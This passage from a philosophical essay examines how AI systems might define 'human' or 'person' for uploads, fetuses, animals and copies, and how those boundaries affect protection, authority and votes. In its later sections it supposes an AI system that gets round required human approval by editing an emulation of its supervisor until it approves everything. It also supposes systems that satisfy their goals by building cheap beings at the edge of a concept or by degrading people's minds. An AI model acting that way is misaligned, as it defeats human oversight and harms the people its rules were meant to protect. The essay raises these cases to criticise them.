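4. So the two accounts can disagree about whether a given future contains our extinction.

On the biological account, we are extinct even if the ten billion uploads remain. An animalist who wants to allow for evolution can widen the account to cover any species suitably related to *Homo sapiens*, but this still excludes the uploads. Sauchelli thinks the wider account also implies that people would be extinct if they replaced everything except their upper brains with machinery to survive an environmental disaster, even if they planned to return to biological bodies later.

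The psychological account also has strange results. If our survival depends on memory, an event that broke the chain of everyone's memories could be an extinction, even if eight billion healthy bodies survived. And if a computer can have the right kind of consciousness, some AI systems might count as part of "us". If only they survived, we would not necessarily be extinct, although it would still be a catastrophe if they had killed everyone else.

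Sauchelli is right that the definitions are incomplete, but a theory of what we are is not enough to complete them. Pigs also have conscious minds and memories. If that were enough to make a being one of us, we would not be extinct as long as pigs survived. The psychological account therefore needs a further link between us and our successors, such as descent or a shared culture, but neither is required for a person to survive until tomorrow.

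Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts from what we value instead, and defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She argues that the survival of human bodies may matter to us in itself. Sauchelli replies that we would need a good reason why this kinship matters before basing policies on it. The loyalty to fellow humans that Bernard Williams defends might be such a reason for people who accept it. Sauchelli doubts that current AI systems count as one of us, but adds that they could still deserve moral recognition, as some animals do. So even if a system correctly concluded that the last human had died, there could still be beings it should protect.

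### Documents that put humans in charge

Governments and companies are already writing rules that rely on the word "human". In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a press release from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails, the first being that AI "does what we want". It doesn't define "human" or "we", but a press release hardly needs to when no uploads exist.

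Microsoft has published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which should guide the development of its models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes the code's opening premise, that "people matter more than AI", and welcomes it as a rejection of the idea that AI could become humanity's peer. The premise is easy to apply to a chatbot, but an upload is arguably both a person and an AI, so a model would have to decide which to treat it as.

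Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, the weight of an instruction depends mostly on the role of whoever gives it: Anthropic itself, a business that builds on the model, or a user. An AI agent can be a user, so an upload that typed a request could be one too, whether or not it was human. But in the same document Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine *human* oversight of AI, and for that purpose it would matter whether the upload was human.

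### Tests that may be wrong in only one direction

One way to act without a full definition is to identify only beings that definitely don't count as people. Yudkowsky proposed this for AI systems that try to predict people, because the most accurate model of a person might be detailed enough to be a person itself. A system that tested millions of such models and deleted the inaccurate ones could kill millions of people during ordinary calculation.

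Yudkowsky's solution is a "nonperson predicate", a test that must return 1 for every person but may return either 1 or 0 for anything else. A 0 therefore proves that something isn't a person, but a 1 is inconclusive. Such a test should be easier to write than a definition of a person, because it can mistake any number of non-persons for persons without anyone dying.

A system that used several of these tests and deleted whatever any one of them cleared would need every test to be perfect. If ten tests each have a 1% chance of wrongly clearing a particular upload, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one clears it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%.

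A test that always returns 1 meets the definition but is useless, because the system could never delete anything. Yudkowsky admits that he has no nontrivial test. A test could clear programs below a certain size, since a very small program surely isn't a person, but the limit is hard to set. A program that stored one number for every neuron in a fruit fly's brain would take up less than a megabyte, so a limit low enough to avoid clearing minds as small as a fly's would clear hardly any of the hospital's software. A limit set at the size of a human brain would clear nearly all of it, but Yudkowsky asks whether a human mind is the simplest kind that can be sentient, and nobody knows.

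Yudkowsky argues that a simplified model might be sentient despite what it leaves out, since the simplified parts still take part in the computation. A commenter on his post asks why the AI system can't work this out for itself. To do so, the system would have to come to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious along the way.

In theory, we would only need to understand consciousness well enough to recognise when it is absent. Yudkowsky suspects that nobody can reach that partial understanding without resolving the whole confusion, which seems right, given how little experts agree about whether fish or fetuses are conscious.

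Even a good test would not settle how the hospital should choose between two possible persons. If the upload's server and a patient's ventilator need the same generator, and it can power only one of them, a test that returns 1 for both gives the system no reason to prefer either.

### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

To choose between possible persons, a system needs some idea of how likely each is to count and how bad it would be to get each one wrong. Let p be the probability that a being belongs in the category, C_in the cost of wrongly including it and C_out the cost of wrongly excluding it. The expected costs are then:

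- (1 − p) × C_in for including it
- p × C_out for excluding it

Including the being is better when the first cost is smaller than the second, which happens when

p > C_in / (C_in + C_out)

Suppose that keeping the hospital's server running when the upload on it doesn't count as human wastes some electricity, a loss of 1, and that wiping the server when the upload does count is a loss of 9. The system should then keep the server running if the probability that the upload counts is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. If the probability is 0.2, keeping the server has an expected loss of 0.8 and wiping it has an expected loss of 1.8, so the system should keep it. If the probability is 0.05, the expected losses are 0.95 and 0.45, so the system should let the technician wipe it.

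The rule's main advantage is that it accounts for how much harm a mistake would do in each case. Suppose the pregnant woman's drug prevents dangerous seizures and nothing else works. Refusing it for the sake of a fetus that doesn't count would do her serious harm, so C_in might also be 9, which raises the threshold to 0.5. If an equally good drug is available that is safe for fetuses, C_in falls to almost nothing, and so does the threshold. A system that assigned a probability of 0.3 to the fetus counting in both cases would recommend switching drugs only in the second.

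The source of the 0.3 is much less clear. The upload's probability depends largely on whether it is conscious, which is a question of fact. But Warren and Noonan could agree about every fact of fetal development, and she would still put the probability near 0 while he put it near 1. Averaging their numbers gives one that neither of them believes. If Waismann was right that past use leaves some cases open, the number also can't be the probability that the word "human" covers the being, because in those cases there would be nothing for the system to be uncertain about. Letting p be the probability that the being matters morally makes more sense, but then the system is estimating which moral theory is true.

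The rule is also easy to abuse when the possible harm is very large. A man could claim that his laptop contains ten million minds and threaten to erase them unless the hospital pays him a small fee. If paying the fee counts as a loss of 1 and erasing each mind as a loss of 9, the threshold for paying is about a 1 in 90 million chance that he is telling the truth. A system could be nearly certain that he was lying and still have to pay. Engineers could have it ignore probabilities below a minimum they choose, but the probability it assigns to a real server full of minds might fall just below that minimum.

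### A million copies with votes

Some mistakes that are harmless once become disastrous when copying an upload repeats them a million times. Suppose a country of 1.5 million living voters has to decide whether an upload of Dave may vote. If the harm of wrongly denying someone a vote is 9 and the harm of one improper vote among so many is 1, the threshold is again 0.1.

Dave's upload then copies itself until there are a million copies, all supporting the same candidate. A candidate needs just over 1.25 million of the 2.5 million votes to win, so the copies' candidate needs only about one in six of the living voters. If the copies turn out not to be people, whoever controls the server has been governing the country, and the 1.5 million living voters have in effect lost their votes. At 9 per voter, that harm is 13.5 million, compared with 9 million for wrongly excluding a million copies. The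 threshold is now 13.5 / (13.5 + 9), or 0.6.

| Uploads asking for a vote | Cost of wrongly including them | Cost of wrongly excluding them | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.5 million | 9 million | 0.6 |

At a probability of 0.3, the rule gives a single upload a vote but gives none to a million copies, even though each copy is as likely to matter as the first. The decision whether to protect uploads doesn't change with their number in this way if the electricity used and the harm of wiping them both add up. A million servers use a million times as much electricity, and wiping them would be a million times as bad, so the ratio stays the same.

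Certainty wouldn't solve the voting problem either. Even if everybody knew that the copies were people, a rich candidate could win an election by copying himself the night before. The living voters would then lose control of their government to people who had every right to be counted. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that including a being does no harm if it really belongs.

One possible remedy is to divide a single vote among all the copies made from one voter. This is fair at first, when the copies all think alike, but very unfair forty years later, when they have led separate lives and each still has only a tiny fraction of a vote. A waiting period before copies can vote might work better, since it would give them time to become different people, and we already make children wait to vote. But a candidate could get around it by making his copies well in advance.

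### Asking what people would decide on reflection

Engineers could have a system work out what people would choose, instead of deciding for themselves what probabilities to use and how bad each outcome would be. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should carry out the "coherent extrapolated volition" of humankind, which is roughly what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The volition is extrapolated because the system predicts what people would want under those conditions, and it is coherent where their wishes agree. The proposal turns the standard of ideal reflection into a procedure that a machine might follow.

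But the proposal is about *humankind*, so someone has to decide who belongs to it before the procedure can start. Suppose there are ten billion uploads and eight billion living people, and that even after perfect reflection, the living people would all exclude uploads and the uploads would all include themselves. Consulting only the living people would support the decision to leave the uploads out, while consulting everybody and going by the majority would support the decision to let them in. Each starting group would endorse its own membership, so the procedure can't settle which group to start with.

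In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether the group whose extrapolated wishes guide an AI should include, among others, embryos, patients in a permanent vegetative state, animals and digital minds. He considers starting with the adults alive when the system is built and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to add anyone. He points out that relatively few beings are at the edge of this group, so it may not matter much whether it includes fetuses. That is reasonable for fetuses, but uploads might outnumber everyone else, and farmed animals already outnumber humans.

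It is also unclear what consulting a fetus would mean. A fetus has no wishes at ten weeks, so the system could only extrapolate the wishes of the adult the fetus could become. That adult would presumably be glad to have been born. Including fetuses in this way would come close to counting them as votes against abortion, and leaving them out would let only people who have already been born decide.

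A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* suggests separating the beings whose wishes the system follows from the beings it treats as sentient. Engineers could specify the first group by pointing at particular people, without worrying much about borderline cases, and let the system work out which beings are sentient. Another commenter agrees that this is possible but replies that we would still have to ask whom to point at. The separation is still useful because a pig or an upload could be safe from harm before anyone had decided whether its wishes should guide the system.

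People might also still disagree after reflection. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal favours restraint where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, which is sensible for a system that could redesign the planet. But restraint isn't neutral in a hospital, because if the system does nothing about the prescription, the woman takes the drug and the fetus is injured.

### Using a different word

Because the boundary of "human" is disputed, engineers could write "person" or "sentient being" in the instruction instead. In the table, "human" means a living member of the species, "person" has Warren's meaning, and both uploads are assumed to be conscious. Ruth is the woman with a profound cognitive disability.

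| Being | Human | Person | Sentient being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ten-week fetus | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Patient in a permanent vegetative state | Yes | No | No, if the diagnosis is right |
| Ruth | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Upload of Dave | No | Yes | Yes |
| Upload of Ruth | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Pig | No | Doubtful | Yes |

"Person" includes Dave's upload but excludes newborns and perhaps Ruth, which hardly anyone who runs a hospital would accept. "Sentient being" covers newborns, Ruth and both uploads, and is probably the better choice for a rule against cruelty. But a system that had to keep every sentient being from harm couldn't allow the hospital kitchen to buy bacon, and it might have to stop an exterminator from killing mice in the basement.

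Replacing "human" with "person" or "sentient" doesn't solve the learning problem. In ordinary text, "person" nearly always refers to a living human, and only philosophers regularly use it for a kind of mind. A system that learned the word from ordinary text could therefore end up with much the same category as before. It could also learn the legal sense, in which a company is a person, and conclude that it mustn't let the hospital's insurer come to harm. Engineers could prevent this by writing out a definition, but they would then have to settle the boundary themselves, which they were hoping to avoid. Which beings count as sentient is even less certain than which count as human. A crab is clearly not human, but finding out whether it can feel pain takes difficult experiments.

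Another commenter on *Nonperson Predicates* doubts that there should be a line at all, and describes caring about a dog far less than about a human but more than about a fly. A system could give each being a weight instead of a yes or no, which fits gradualism about fetuses very well. But weights add up, so if a pig counts for a tenth as much as a patient, a fire crew that can save either twenty pigs in a barn or one patient in a ward should save the pigs. Most people would reject this kind of conclusion however small the weight was, and a smaller weight only raises the number of pigs needed to reach it.

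### Exploiting the boundary

All of these approaches become less reliable once something valuable depends on the answer, because people then have a reason to change the beings, as well as the rule, to get the answer they want. For example, a human face is excellent evidence of a human mind at a bus stop, but it would be weaker evidence if someone had manufactured the face to pass a test.

Suppose a government pays companies to house uploads, at a fixed rate for each one that a classifier accepts as human. The classifier uses the toy rule under which a program without a body needs all four mental features to count as human. The most profitable program will have the cheapest memory, reasoning, language and self-awareness that the classifier still accepts. It will have no capacity for joy or pain unless that capacity costs nothing extra, because the rule gives feeling no weight. A company could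 fill its servers with such programs and collect the money that was meant for people like Dave.

An AI system could do the same without greed. If its goal is to increase the number of thriving humans, it has most reason to build the things that satisfy its concepts of "thriving" and "human" with the fewest resources. These things would cluster just inside the boundary, where the concept is least reliable.

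The biological boundary is harder to exploit in this way, because making a baby takes nine months and a woman willing to carry it. But a clinic can create embryos much faster than anyone can raise children, and if each frozen embryo brought a payment, clinics would have a reason to stockpile them.

The opposite trick is to remove someone from the category. An upload's owners could do this by deleting a mental feature that the category requires. Living people would also be at risk if a system used "person" to decide whom to protect. A system ordered never to let a person suffer could obey by damaging people's minds until they no longer counted as persons, after which nothing it did to them would break the order.

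Judging an act by the status its victim had beforehand would prevent much of this. Damaging a person's mind would then count as injuring a person, even if what remained no longer qualified as one. The system would have to compare the victim with the original, not with its state the day before, or an owner could avoid the rule by deleting one small ability a week. The rule can't help with newly made beings, which had no earlier status. For these, it would be safer to bar anyone who profits from a being's classification from running the test. It would also help to cap what any one maker can gain, so that Dave's sponsor gets no benefit from making copies beyond the cap.

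People have exploited such a boundary before. Under the United States Constitution of 1787, three-fifths of a state's enslaved people counted toward its seats in the House of Representatives. Enslaved people couldn't vote, so counting them gave them no power and gave their enslavers more seats. A company that owned a million uploads and told them how to vote would be in a similar position, even if all of them were legally human.

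### Protection, authority and votes

Human societies categorize people differently for different purposes. A newborn has the full protection of the law but has no authority over others and can't vote. A tourist has the same right as a citizen not to be murdered but can't vote in the country's elections. An AI system could similarly use separate concepts for whom to protect, whom to obey and who can vote.

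The error-cost rule gives one reason to do this. The table uses a probability of 0.5 that uploads count, with illustrative costs.

| Purpose | Cost of wrongly including | Cost of wrongly excluding | Threshold | Decision at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting an upload from deletion | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | Include |
| Letting an upload control an AI system | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | Exclude |
| Giving a million copies a vote each | 13.5 million | 9 million | 0.6 | Exclude |

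A better reason is that the purposes raise different questions, not just different thresholds for the same question. Suppose an AI system needs a human's approval before it does anything dangerous. The system emulates its supervisor, edits the emulation until it approves of everything, and asks it for permission. If uploads count as human for every purpose, the system has followed its instructions. The edited emulation may well be conscious, in which case it would be wrong to torture or delete it. But it still shouldn't be in charge, because the system it is supposed to supervise has chosen its opinions. Burnham's principle that humans must always retain control would offer no protection if AI systems could create the humans who control them.

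So a being's authority over something should depend partly on its independence from that thing, which is irrelevant to whether the being can suffer. Voting also raises a question of fair shares. If one person created a million others overnight, giving each of them a vote could be unfair even if they were all undoubtedly people.

Using separate concepts for protection and authority carries a serious danger, though, because beings with protection but no power depend on the goodwill of those who have both. For centuries, the law in most countries made it a crime to kill women but did not let them vote, and the men who made those laws often said that women were well looked after. If uploads turn out to be people, the principle that "humans must always retain control" could be used to justify ruling ten billion of them forever. An AI system trained to enforce the narrow concept of authority might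 make this harder to correct.

It seems better to accept the separation and provide a way to move from one side to the other. Children reach voting age, and immigrants can become citizens. An upload might likewise gain a vote after some years outside its maker's control, and it might gain authority over AI systems only once independent examiners could show that nobody had edited it for that purpose. Nobody yet knows how to check this. Until someone does, a system that protects an upload but doesn't take orders from it treats it unfairly if it is a person, but much less unfairly than a system that deletes it.
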